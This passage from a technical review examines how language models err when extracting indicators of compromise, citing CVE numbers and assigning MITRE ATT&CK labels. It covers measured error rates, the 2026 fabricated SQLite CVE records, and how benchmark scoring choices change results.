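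The models had to pick the malicious items out of each report. For comparison, the researchers applied two static rules. One lists every artifact in the report, and the other lists only those that the sample created or modified. The table's recall and F1 scores are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: every artifact | 1,472 | 15,019 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
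| Rule: created or modified | 1,472 | 2,115 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 1,107 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 1,109 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 1,011 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The models are much better than the rules at leaving out harmless items. The gap is widest for files, where the rules have precisions of 0.07 and 0.40 and the three models average 0.80. But the models missed about 70% to 75% of the indicators. Although these are 2026 models, their overall precision is mostly below what GPT-4o achieved on published articles. The main reason is probably that they worked from raw evidence, though the tests differ in other ways too.

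Vasan and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to the models' reliance on how a value looks. The models report harmless items that look suspicious and overlook malicious ones that look ordinary. For example, they missed paths in legitimate software's folders where the malware had modified files. Similarly, the models in AuditBench raised false alarms because they relied heavily on the names of files and tasks. To recognize an ordinary-looking path as malicious, a model has to trace it back to the process that changed it, which is hard to do in one pass over thousands of events.

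Reporting a harmless item as an indicator can cause damage. Attackers often misuse programs that come with Windows, such as PowerShell, and some older extraction systems listed their hashes as indicators. A company that blocked such a hash would disable a standard tool on its own machines.

The recall figures probably exaggerate how much information a reader would lose. Many of the labeled indicators are nearly identical paths that a single behavior produced. If malware writes the same file into 20 folders, an explanation that gives one of the paths conveys most of what happened but includes only one of the 20 indicators. Someone who has to clean up the machine would still need the other 19.

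The precision figures may be flattering, because the researchers ran each model three times on each report and kept only the items that appeared at least twice. If an item appears in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it survives this vote is

3p² − 2p³

A false indicator that appears in 10% of runs passes the vote only 2.8% of the time, while a real one that appears in 90% of runs passes 97% of the time. The vote removes sporadic mistakes, including most random copying errors, but keeps mistakes that a model makes consistently. An analyst who runs a model once will probably see more false indicators than the table suggests.

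### A report without a hash

Leaving out a single indicator can make the rest of an explanation impossible to check. *LLMs in Security Research* (2026), from the antivirus maker G DATA, describes such a case. The company received a file that its products hadn't detected, along with a link to an article that supposedly analyzed it as malware. G DATA's analysts found the file was clean.

Either the article was wrong or it was about a different file, and the analysts never found out which. A hash would have shown which, but the article gave none. It listed the IDs of some browser extensions, but those IDs now led to different files from the ones in the analysis.

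The analysts thought the article's wording sounded like AI, but they had no proof, so this isn't a documented language-model error. G DATA considers authorship irrelevant because nobody could verify the findings either way. An altered hash might have been worse than a missing one, because it wouldn't have matched the file and the analysts would have concluded that they had the wrong sample.

### Why inventions and omissions need separate measures

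The rule that lists everything the malware created or modified has a higher F1 score than all three language models. Few analysts would prefer its output, which contains about 80 items per report, most of them harmless. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which suits neither of the main uses of an indicator list. Vasan and colleagues emphasize precision because a false entry in a blocklist can interrupt legitimate work at every company that uses it, while a missing entry means one lost chance to detect an attack. When analysts clean up an infected machine, a missing entry may leave the attacker a way back in, while a false one takes a few minutes to check.

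Different kinds of error can also get the same F1. In the invented alert about invoice.docm, the attacker's address is 203.0.113.24. Suppose the log also contains a connection to the company's own mail server. One explanation lists the attacker's address as 203.0.113.42, another lists only the mail server, and a third lists no address. All three miss the attacker's address, so their recall and F1 on addresses are zero. But an analyst who acts on the first will block an unrelated address, one who acts on the second will cut off the company's email, and one who acts on the third will block nothing.

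The altered address also counts as two errors, a wrong item and a missed one. A model that identifies the right indicator but miscopies it can therefore appear to have invented one indicator and overlooked another.

Precision alone doesn't reveal invention either. The rule that lists every artifact has a precision of only 0.09, but it never invents anything, because all of its 15,019 wrong items are in the reports. The models' wrong items could be harmless values from the reports, altered values or pure inventions, and the published counts don't distinguish them. It would be more informative to split the errors:

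precision = 1 − invented share − misclassified share

The invented share is the fraction of reported values that do not occur in the telemetry, including altered and carried-over values. The misclassified share is the fraction of reported values that occur in the telemetry but aren't malicious indicators. Neither share counts omissions, whose rate equals 1 − recall.

Invented values are easier to measure than omissions. A text search can find most invented values, so a company could measure their share on every live alert without labeling anything. To measure omissions, someone has to go through the evidence and list everything the explanation should have contained.

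The list of indicators used to check a model's answers may itself be wrong. Froudakis and colleagues used expert-checked labels to build PRISM, a benchmark of 1,791 indicators from 50 threat reports. They also examined two existing indicator sources that don't rely on language models. These sources flagged harmless domains, listed values that weren't in the reports and left out real indicators. A researcher who checked a model against such a source would penalize it for rejecting a harmless domain, and wouldn't notice when it missed an indicator that was also missing from the source.

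## Nonexistent and misassigned CVE numbers

A text search of the telemetry exposes most invented indicators but helps little with CVE numbers. Raw logs rarely contain them, so a model that cites one in an explanation has usually recalled it, guessed it or looked it up.

### One hundred real numbers and one hundred fakes

Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, tested ChatGPT on real and made-up CVE numbers. They picked 100 real ones at random from GitHub's database of advisories, which are short notices describing a flaw, the products it affects and its severity. They generated another 100 with a script and discarded any that appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government database that republishes CVE records and adds analysis. They ran the tests from April to June 2024 on an unnamed version of ChatGPT that is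 now more than two years old. One person graded all the answers.

| ChatGPT received | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real numbers | Write the advisory | 96 believable, 95 totally different from the original |
| 100 fake numbers | Write the advisory | 97 believable |
| 100 fake numbers | Say whether the number is real | 0 recognized as fake |
| 100 real advisories | Give the CVE number | 94 correct |
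| Its own advisories for the real numbers | Give the CVE number | 1 matched the starting number |
| Its own advisories for the fake numbers | Give the CVE number | 90 nonexistent, 10 existing |

The paper calls an advisory "reliable" if it is believable. An advisory failed if, for example, its publication year differed from the year in the CVE number. The 96% therefore measures style. When the grader compared the same advisories with the originals, only five had any connection to the real flaw, and none closely matched it.

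The prompt for writing advisories asked for six labeled fields and no other text, which left no place to indicate that a CVE number was unknown. But ChatGPT also failed to identify any of the fake numbers when the researchers asked directly whether they were real. The researchers don't report its answers for real numbers, so it may have called every number real.

These tests involve three different abilities: recognizing that a CVE number exists, recalling which flaw it denotes, and finding the number for a described flaw. ChatGPT showed no sign of recognizing which numbers exist and could recall almost none of the flaws they denote, but it seemed excellent at matching descriptions to numbers.

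The 94% is odd because web pages often put a CVE number before the description, so a model trained to predict the next word should be better at producing the description from the number than the number from the description. ChatGPT may have copied the number from the prompt. The paper's sample advisory begins with a line that gives the CVE number, and Abdullah and colleagues don't say whether they removed this line before asking for the number.

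The 1% figure overstates the failure, because most of ChatGPT's own advisories described something other than the flaw assigned to the starting number, so that number would also have been a wrong answer. Advisories based on fake numbers usually had no right answer. The ten existing numbers ChatGPT gave are more dangerous than the nonexistent ones, because a lookup would find them.

### Newer models, with and without lookup

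Nobody appears to have repeated the fake-number test on models from 2026. The closest newer results come from *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which described a type of software weakness to ten models and asked them for a CVE that is an example of it. The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog with entries such as "out-of-bounds write". The table gives F1 scores for three of the models and the average of all ten.

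| Model | Memory only | Plain search | Tailored search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Average of ten | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Plain search retrieves the records whose wording is most similar to the question. In the tailored version, the model first rewrites the description in the vocabulary of the database it will search. Plain search usually found the right record, but in this group of tasks that record ranked fourth on average, behind several similar ones that the model then had to tell apart.

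The memory-only scores probably understate what the models know. Thousands of CVEs can share one type of weakness, so if the answer key contains only one of them, a model can name a valid example and get no credit. The scores also don't show how many of the wrong answers were nonexistent CVE numbers.

*CortexCTI* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, ran this task on newer models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.68 when they could search the reference files with ordinary shell commands. They scored 0.76 and 0.82, respectively, with tools that fetch a record by its identifier and follow its official links to other records. GPT-5.4 scored 0.70 with these tools on 192 further questions. The paper did not test the models from memory alone. Its database held only 3,011 CVE records, so searching the full list would probably be harder.

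A model can still lose track of the right record after looking it up. In a related task, GPT-5.4 had to name the type of weakness behind a CVE. It found the right record with its first shell search, but then moved on to an unrelated CVE and gave the wrong type. With the specialized tools, it followed the link in the original record and answered correctly.

Some descriptions contain too little information to identify a CVE. In *HackerSignal* (2026), a benchmark that links hacker-community data to CVE records, a search system missed the right record for three recurring reasons. The description was generic enough to fit several CVEs, it mentioned a product version missing from the record, or it used a nickname such as Log4Shell when the record had only formal identifiers.

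The benchmark also includes 1,964 forum posts that cite a CVE. The researchers hid the CVE numbers and had five search models look for the right record among 340,536. Each search scored 1 if the right record came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The best model averaged 0.078, compared with 0.711 for the best system on queries from structured sources. Telemetry probably resembles a CVE description even less than a forum post does.

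### The false SQLite records

Looking up a CVE number helps only if the record it finds is accurate. In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 advisories, probably machine-written, about the image library libraw, the audio library ESP32-audioI2S, and SQLite, a small database engine that many phones, browsers and other programs include.

MITRE, a CVE numbering authority, gave these advisories real CVE numbers. CIRCL's copy of one record, *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026), shows that MITRE reserved the number on June 7 and published the record on July 27. The SQLite advisories described use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) repeated the claim that a remote attacker could crash SQLite, leak data or possibly run code, though NVD had not yet given the flaw its own score.

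High scores followed. The Linux vendor Red Hat initially gave CVE-2026-51302 the maximum severity of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6.

Maintainers who read the code soon became suspicious. On July 28, Nair (2026) opened a ticket, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*, asking the maintainer of SQLite for Fedora, a Linux distribution, to check one of the reports. Petr Khartskhaev closed the ticket in under five hours, calling that report and CVE-2026-51296 "completely bogus". Both reports named SQLite 3.41, which doesn't contain the code in question. The line numbers matched only the latest version, and the supplied demonstration didn't reproduce the flaw.

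The next day, SQLite's creator warned users in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026). The Linux vendor SUSE had told him that it ran many of the reports through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. Claude did better than ChatGPT had in 2024, but its test was easier because it had a detailed description as well as a CVE number. Hipp gives no counts, and nobody reported how often Claude would misclassify genuine CVEs as fabricated.

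On July 30, the software security company JFrog published *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), which reports tests of six CVE records. Berger compared each record with SQLite's source code, then ran the advisory's demonstration query on a version of SQLite built to detect memory errors.

| Record | Severity | What the source code showed | Demonstration query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | SQLite gained the cited function only in 2025, long after version 3.41.0 | Ran normally |
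| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The release that supposedly fixed the flaw made no change to the file | Invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines are a comment and an unrelated memory allocation | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | The cited function is absent from version 3.41.0 | Stopped at malformed JSON |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The advisory cites lines 3555 and 3575 of a 2,706-line file | Stopped while reading JSON |
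| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The cited function takes different arguments, and SQLite clears the pointer after use | Ran normally |

Three of the queries failed before they reached the code they were meant to attack. These failures are weak evidence against the three records because a real flaw can come with a broken demonstration, so the case against them depends on the source code.

Several of the cited functions exist in later versions. Whoever or whatever wrote the advisories may have worked from recent code and attached the wrong version number, so the flaws could be real in newer releases. Khartskhaev ruled this out for the JSON code behind the two reports in the Fedora ticket, because the function returns immediately after each release of memory. For CVE-2026-51302, Berger found that the function said to release memory only recycles index numbers.

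The evidence about the rest of the batch is weaker. Berger concludes that 54 of the 55 advisories were complete fabrications and that one contained a real bug with unverified details, but the published source comparisons and query results cover only six. For the whole collection, Berger relies on signs such as a warning from GPTZero, which tries to detect machine-written text. Even if correct, that warning wouldn't show that the bugs were fabricated, because machine-written text can describe a real bug.

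News coverage blurred this difference. The Next Web's headline, *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented*, treats all 54 alike. SC Media says the 49 advisories outside JFrog's six concern libraw and ESP32-audioI2S, but CVE-2026-51298, the subject of the Fedora ticket, concerns SQLite. So does another withdrawn record, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51294* (2026).

MITRE rejected the records on July 31. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, says it seems to have rejected all of them. If so, it probably also rejected the record of the one real bug.

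Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that most numbering authorities trust the people who report flaws in other organizations' software, because the authorities often lack the money or equipment to check the reports. According to Hipp, MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers. NVD's analysts used to provide a second check, but Berger writes that they paused detailed analysis in February 2024 after a surge in reports. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026), participants describe sharply higher workloads and complain of hallucinations, duplicates and low-quality submissions.

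Rejecting the CVE records didn't immediately correct the copies. The SUSE data that CIRCL collected still rated CVE-2026-51297 "important" early on August 1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* opens with "A flaw was found in SQLite" and only later explains that SQLite's developers consider the flaw fictitious. A search tool that retrieved only the opening would give a language model a false description from a reputable source.

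A CVE number can therefore be in the official list without referring to a real vulnerability. Between July 27 and July 31, a model with a lookup tool could have attributed an alert to one of these nonexistent flaws and linked to a government database as proof.

### Checking a CVE number in an explanation

An analyst can check a CVE number in five steps, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Look for the number in the official CVE list. This exposes CVE-1900-48213 in the invented alert about invoice.docm. It would also have caught 90 of the 100 numbers that ChatGPT gave for its advisories on fakes.
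2. Check the record's current status. A saved page or another organization's copy may predate a rejection.
3. Compare the affected product and versions with the software on the machine. This catches most numbers that belong to an unrelated product. CVE-2026-51304 had only "n/a" for vendor and product, which makes the comparison impossible and is a warning sign in itself. The supplier's own security page can help here, and SQLite's listed none of JFrog's six.
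4. If the record or its advisory cites code, find that code in the affected version and see whether it behaves as described. This usually requires access to the source code and someone who can read it.
5. Look in the alert's telemetry for evidence that an attacker used the flaw.

Suppose a server running SQLite 3.41.0 had raised an alert on July 28, and a model had explained it with CVE-2026-51297. The explanation would have passed the first three checks, because the number was in the list, the record was active, and the version matched. It would have failed only the fourth, because the function in the advisory isn't in that version. By August 1, the record was no longer active, so the second check would have been enough to catch the error.

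The last check matters even when the vulnerability is real and present on the machine, because those facts show only that an attack was possible. For Log4Shell, an analyst would look for a request containing the text that triggers the flaw, followed by a connection from the Java program to the attacker's server. The log in the invoice.docm alert contains no comparable evidence, so the explanation shouldn't have included a CVE number.

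## How a tactic or technique label goes wrong and how mappings are scored

A CVE number refers to one flaw in particular products, so an analyst can often rule it out by checking what software the machine runs. But an ATT&CK label refers to a kind of behavior that many unrelated attacks share. Most wrong labels are therefore hard to spot, because they describe something the attacker could well have done. They are also hard to count, because the same answers can score very differently under different reasonable scoring rules.

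### Wrong numbers and near neighbors

The easiest error to catch is an identifier that doesn't exist. T1999 has the right format, but a search of the catalog finds nothing.

That search is less useful when the number belongs to a different technique. Suppose an explanation says that malware bypassed User Account Control, the Windows prompt that appears before a program gets administrator rights, and labels this T1556.004. That number exists, but it stands for tampering with the login process of a network device such as a router. The correct number is T1548.002. A program that checks only whether the number exists will miss the error, which can be caught by comparing the number with the name beside it. A human reader will probably go by the name and be right, but dashboards and search tools usually go by the number, so they would file the alert under attacks on routers.

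Sometimes a label's number and name agree, but the attacker did something slightly different. In the invoice.docm alert, the label was T1053.005 (Scheduled Task), but the attacker used a registry entry, so the right label was T1547.001 (Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder). The parent technique, T1547, would have been correct but vague, and a sibling such as T1547.004 would have been wrong because it concerns a different part of the registry.

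How specific a label should be depends on the evidence. Das, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, mapped 150 threat reports to ATT&CK by hand. They chose the tactic, then the most specific technique that the report supported, and used the parent technique when there wasn't enough evidence for a sub-technique. Under this rule, T1547 would be right for a log that shows only that a program starts at logon, but incomplete for the invoice.docm log, which shows the registry entry.

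Some of the confusion comes from the ATT&CK catalog itself. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) gives the example of rootkits, which hide an attacker's presence on a machine. ATT&CK has a Rootkit technique for enterprise networks (T1014) and another for industrial control systems (T0851). It also has a sub-technique for modified system firmware (T1542.001), which seems to cover firmware rootkits. Different analysts could label the same infection with any combination of the three.

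### Labels that fit the threat but not the evidence

Saha and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to list the techniques in a 2022 report on malware from a threat group called Lyceum. The list included T1018, Remote System Discovery, in which an attacker looks for other machines on the network. When they asked why, the reply was that the report didn't mention this, but that "many backdoors and malware engage in network reconnaissance".

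The label is unsupported but not a foolish guess, because some techniques are very common. Of the 152 threat groups in the version of ATT&CK that Saha and colleagues studied, 79 get victims to open a malicious file, 69 use PowerShell and 46 collect information about the infected system. Their counts for the ten most common techniques add up to 615, so the average group uses about four of the ten. A program that always listed those ten without reading anything would have a precision of about 40% against the average group's profile. It would do worse on a single incident, because a profile combines many reports.

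Some techniques also tend to occur together. For pairs of techniques, Saha and colleagues divided the number of groups that use both by the number that use the more common one. The result was 0.95 for emails with malicious links and victims clicking malicious links. A model that is given evidence of such an email and adds the label for the click will usually be right about the group, but an analyst handling an alert needs to know whether this user clicked.

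### Labels from before the Stealth tactic

A label can also be wrong because the catalog has changed. On April 28, 2026, MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK, which split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, for avoiding detection, and Defense Impairment, for disabling or breaking defenses. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains what happened to the identifiers:

| Before version 19 | From version 19 |
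|---|---|
| TA0005, Defense Evasion | TA0005, Stealth, and TA0112, Defense Impairment |
| T1562, T1562.001 and T1562.006 | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools |
| Other sub-techniques of T1562, Impair Defenses | New numbers under Defense Impairment |

A few Defense Evasion techniques moved to other tactics, such as Execution. In the separate catalog for industrial control systems, MITRE revoked nine techniques and replaced each with a sub-technique. Default Credentials, for example, became Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials.

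The label T1562.001 for disabling antivirus software was therefore correct on April 27 but outdated on April 28. MITRE's *Impair Defenses* page lists T1562.001 as Disable or Modify Tools, a name that now belongs to T1685. Models will probably keep producing the old number for some time, because most text about the technique predates the change. A reader who looks up the old number will still learn what the attacker did, so it makes sense to count outdated labels separately from labels for the wrong technique.

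TA0005 is more troublesome because MITRE reused the number, so a check that the number exists will pass whether the model used the old meaning or the new one. Elastic warns that each alert in its product stores its own copy of the label. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts about disabled antivirus software along with new ones about hidden files.

The October 2026 version even restored a technique for mobile devices that had last appeared in version 11, according to MITRE. Checking programs and benchmarks therefore both have to account for the version a label came from. For example, a benchmark using an answer key from before April 2026 would count T1685 as wrong.

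### Eight techniques in the table, eleven in the answer

The Lyceum report shows how much a score depends on the reference list. The report ended with a table of eight techniques, none of them sub-techniques. Saha and colleagues removed the table and gave GPT-4 the rest. It returned 11 identifiers, seven for techniques and four for sub-techniques. Only two were in the table:

precision = 2/11 ≈ 0.18

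recall = 2/8 = 0.25

F1 = 2 × 2 / (11 + 8) = 4/19 ≈ 0.21

The last line divides twice the number of matches by the combined length of the two lists, a shortcut equivalent to the usual formula.

Part of this poor result was unavoidable because the table contains no sub-techniques. GPT-4's four sub-techniques could not match any of its entries exactly, so GPT-4's precision could not have exceeded 7/11. Giving credit for sub-techniques whose parent techniques are in the table could only raise the score.

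Saha and colleagues checked the other nine identifiers by hand and found that seven were false and two were valid but missing from the table. One of the valid ones was T1547.001, since the report describes a file "written into the Startup folder in order to maintain persistence". Adding the two techniques to the reference list would raise precision to 4/11 (0.36), recall to 4/10 (0.40) and F1 to 8/21 (0.38).

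That nearly doubles F1, though most of GPT-4's answers are still wrong. The new recall is also uncertain. It would be lower if the report describes techniques that both the table and GPT-4 missed. But some of the table's techniques may appear nowhere else in the report, and GPT-4 could not fairly be expected to find those.

Incomplete reference lists are probably common. ATT&CK lists the same eight techniques from this report for Lyceum, which suggests that a contributor copied the table. Saha and colleagues then searched for explicit technique numbers in 920 reports that ATT&CK cites. Only 122 contained any. These covered 63 groups and mentioned 470 different techniques, more than the 451 that ATT&CK links to all 152 groups.

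Expert labels contain mistakes too. Two researchers reviewed 147 of the technique mappings in the dataset by Das and colleagues, rating each as supported, partially supported or unsupported. They gave the same rating in 132 cases, or 90%, but their weighted kappa was only 0.67. After discussing their differences, they dropped or changed 34 mappings, or 23%. They were only judging labels someone else had chosen, so two people labeling a report from scratch would probably agree less.

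### What counts as a match

Even with a perfect reference list, a scorer has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. The table shows how five possible labels for the registry entry in the invoice.docm alert would score under three rules. The correct label is T1547.001.

| Label | Exact match | Same parent technique | Same tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1547.001, Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder | Right | Right | Right |
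| T1547, the parent | Wrong | Right | Right |
| T1547.004, a sibling | Wrong | Right | Right |
| T1053.005, Scheduled Task | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| T1018, Remote System Discovery | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Scoring by parent technique gives the same credit to a vague label (the parent technique) as to a false one (a sibling sub-technique). A finer rule could give the parent half credit and the sibling none, since only the sibling leads an analyst to the wrong part of the registry.

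Scores also depend on how many guesses are allowed. Some systems produce a ranked list of labels. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first label, while top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is anywhere in the first five. With 15 tactics, five picked at random would include the right one a third of the time. Top-5 accuracy suits a tool that offers an analyst a list of suggestions, but most alert explanations state one label as fact, so top-1 accuracy is the relevant measure for them.

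The choice of average can change a score just as much. A micro average pools all the answers, so common techniques dominate. A macro average scores each technique separately and weights them equally. Suppose 90 alerts involve PowerShell and 10 involve registry run keys, and a model labels all 100 as PowerShell. Its micro-F1 is 0.90. Its F1 is 0.95 on PowerShell and zero on run keys, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

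Das and colleagues report a gap of this kind for a model judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which rated the 147 mappings on the same three-point scale as the human reviewers. Its micro-F1 was 0.939 and its macro-F1 was 0.719. Most of the mappings were supported, so micro-F1 is a weak measure of how well the judge recognized the bad ones.

### A benchmark that ignored wrong answers

Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, found several of these problems in CTI-REALM, a benchmark in which a model reads threat reports, searches a database of telemetry and writes a detection rule. One of its five scores measures how well the model identified the ATT&CK techniques involved. The benchmark calculates it as a Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of different items in the two lists together:

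J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the model's list and B is the answer key. The index normally penalizes wrong answers because they make the combined list longer. But CTI-REALM searches the model's output only for identifiers that are in the key, so A never contains a wrong answer and the combined list is always just the key. The index therefore equals recall, and a model that printed all of ATT&CK would get a perfect score.

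The search also covers the model's reasoning, so a model gets credit for a technique that it considered and rejected. But it gets no credit for a sub-technique if the key contains only the parent. Models are never instructed to give identifiers. In 38 of the 50 tasks, the key contains a single technique, although an attack usually involves several. If a model correctly named four techniques in such a task, including the one in the key, its ordinary precision would be only 1/4.

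Garg and colleagues therefore scored the labels that each model attached to its final detection rule. Three model judges, in three trials each, decided whether a label matched a technique in the key, and a label could match even if its identifier was different. Labels that the judges considered correct but that were missing from the key did not affect the score. About one time in eight, the rule had no labels and scored zero.

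The table compares the scores of six of the 26 models tested. An exact match means the model's output contained every technique in the task's key.

| Model | Original score | Exact match | Macro-F1 | F1 of final labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
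| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The ranking changes a great deal. Qwen3.8-27B falls from joint first of the 26 models to fifteenth, and GPT-5.6-sol rises from seventeenth to joint sixth. GPT-5.6-sol's final labels also had the highest precision of any model's, 0.83, which the original score could not show.

Access to the models' reasoning may explain part of this. The four models that gained most from the new score, GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna and Grok-4.6, are also the four that return their reasoning in encrypted form, which can't be searched for identifiers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5 returns no reasoning text either and did well on the original score. Another likely cause is that the judges accepted sub-techniques that the exact search had rejected.

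The new score has weaknesses too. All three judges are among the 26 models they graded, though their majority verdicts agreed on 89% of the labels. A model can also get credit for the wrong identifier if the judges recognize the intended technique, even though that identifier would send a dashboard to the wrong entry.

### Near misses in three attack campaigns

If wrong labels tend to be close to the right ones, an exact score exaggerates how misleading they are. Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Reports*, tested this with 90 reports on three well-known incidents. Two were supply-chain attacks that hid malicious code in SolarWinds network software and in the compression tool XZ Utils. In the third, attackers exploited the Log4Shell flaw in the Log4j software. For each incident, the researchers combined the techniques that a method found in any of the reports and compared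 them with those that experts had found in the same reports.

This pooling is a scoring choice. A method gets full credit for a technique even if it finds the technique in only one report, but a mistake in one report also counts against the whole campaign.

Haque and colleagues focus their error analysis on the best of 29 methods, a small 2024 model (Llama 3.1 8B) they had fine-tuned for the task. Its prompt included the five ATT&CK techniques whose descriptions were most similar to the text. For each false positive, they looked for the correct technique with the most similar description. They then checked whether the two techniques shared a tactic and whether their similarity reached 0.7, where 1 is the maximum.

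| Campaign | False positives | Shared a tactic | Similar description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | 15 | 6 (40.0%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| XZ Utils | 26 | 13 (50.0%) | 5 (19.2%) |
| Log4j | 24 | 19 (79.2%) | 3 (12.5%) |

Across all the campaigns, 38 of 65 false positives (58%) shared a tactic with the nearest correct technique, compared with 79.2% for Log4j. The paper's introduction seems to apply the 79.2% only to errors between similarly described techniques, but the results show that it is a share of all the Log4j false positives. Of the three results, Log4j had the highest share with a common tactic but the lowest share with a similar description, which is possible because techniques can serve the same goal without resembling each other.

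These shares are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Each campaign involved many correct techniques, so even a random wrong label might share a tactic with the correct technique closest to it. The similarity search may also have steered the model toward near misses by putting similar techniques in its prompt. The most commonly shared tactics were Defense Evasion and Discovery, and MITRE has since split Defense Evasion, so some of these pairs may no longer share a tactic.

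A false positive can occur when the model finds the correct technique but adds a second one, not only when it confuses two techniques. All eight language-model methods wrongly reported T1190 (attacks on public-facing applications). All 15 text classifiers the researchers tested did too, and they also wrongly reported T1059 (command and script interpreters) and T1566 (phishing). Some sub-techniques of T1059 and T1566 are among the ten most common in the counts by Saha and colleagues, so these errors look more like guesses about typical attacks than confusion between techniques.

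Other errors are clearer cases of confusion. The model mixed up T1587, Develop Capabilities, with T1588, Obtain Capabilities, which differ in whether the attackers made their tools or got them from someone else. A threat report may discuss this, but telemetry from the victim's machines rarely shows it, so an alert explanation usually has no basis for choosing either. The model also confused T1219, Remote Access Software, with T1021, Remote Services. For this pair, telemetry may show whether the attacker installed a remote-control program or logged in through a service that was already running.

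Near misses can still leave a company less protected if it uses the labels to choose its defenses. Haque and colleagues matched each technique to recommended security measures. For SolarWinds, the correct techniques matched 35 measures, and even the most successful methods missed eight of them.

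## Measured error rates in tactic and technique mapping

Published F1 scores for ATT&CK technique labels range from near zero to almost 0.9. Scoring rules and the age of the models explain part of this spread, but much also depends on the model's input, which may be a raw log of a machine's activity, the detection rule behind an alert, or an analyst's article that already explains the attack.

### Sandbox reports

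Vasan and colleagues reused the 45 sandbox reports and three 2026 models from their indicator experiment to test technique labeling. The models had to list the ATT&CK techniques that each report demonstrated. The analysts' answer key contained 254 labels, an average of 5.6 per report.

For comparison, the researchers ran Sigma, an open library of detection rules. Each Sigma rule is labeled with the techniques it detects, so a rule that fires on a report also gives the report those labels. The precision and recall figures in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

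| Method | Right | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma rules | 37 | 160 | 217 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 161 | 27 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 102 | 53 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GLM 5.2 | 186 | 74 | 68 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The three models have almost the same F1 but make different errors. Opus missed 27 labels and added 161 wrong ones, or 3.6 per report, so an analyst would have to reject about four in ten of its labels. GLM added fewer than half as many wrong labels but missed 68 correct ones. GLM's errors are less harmful in an alert explanation that presents its labels as facts, but an investigator who wants a list of things to check might prefer Opus because it misses fewer labels.

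As with the indicators, these answers survived a vote over three runs, so a single run would probably contain more stray labels.

Sigma's low score is weak evidence against rules in general. Its rules are written for Windows event logs, so the researchers had to convert the sandbox reports into that format. Almost half of the applicable rules detect suspicious command lines and newly started programs, and malware that works through direct system calls leaves few traces of either kind.

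F1 fell only slightly, to 0.66 or 0.67, when the sub-technique also had to match. Vasan and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the techniques but have difficulty determining whether a particular report contains evidence for one. For ten techniques, every model claimed the technique in some reports where the analysts hadn't found it and missed it in others where they had.

All three models also missed masquerading (T1036), which the analysts had found in 21 of the 45 reports. In masquerading, an attacker disguises something malicious as legitimate, for example by giving a file the name of a Windows program. This fits the indicator results, where the models overlooked malicious files with ordinary-looking paths. A model that judges by appearance will tend to miss such disguises.

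Even so, recall was far higher than for indicators on the same reports, probably because one trace of a behavior is enough to label its technique, while the answer key for indicators counted every near-identical path separately.

### Kernel records of Linux attacks

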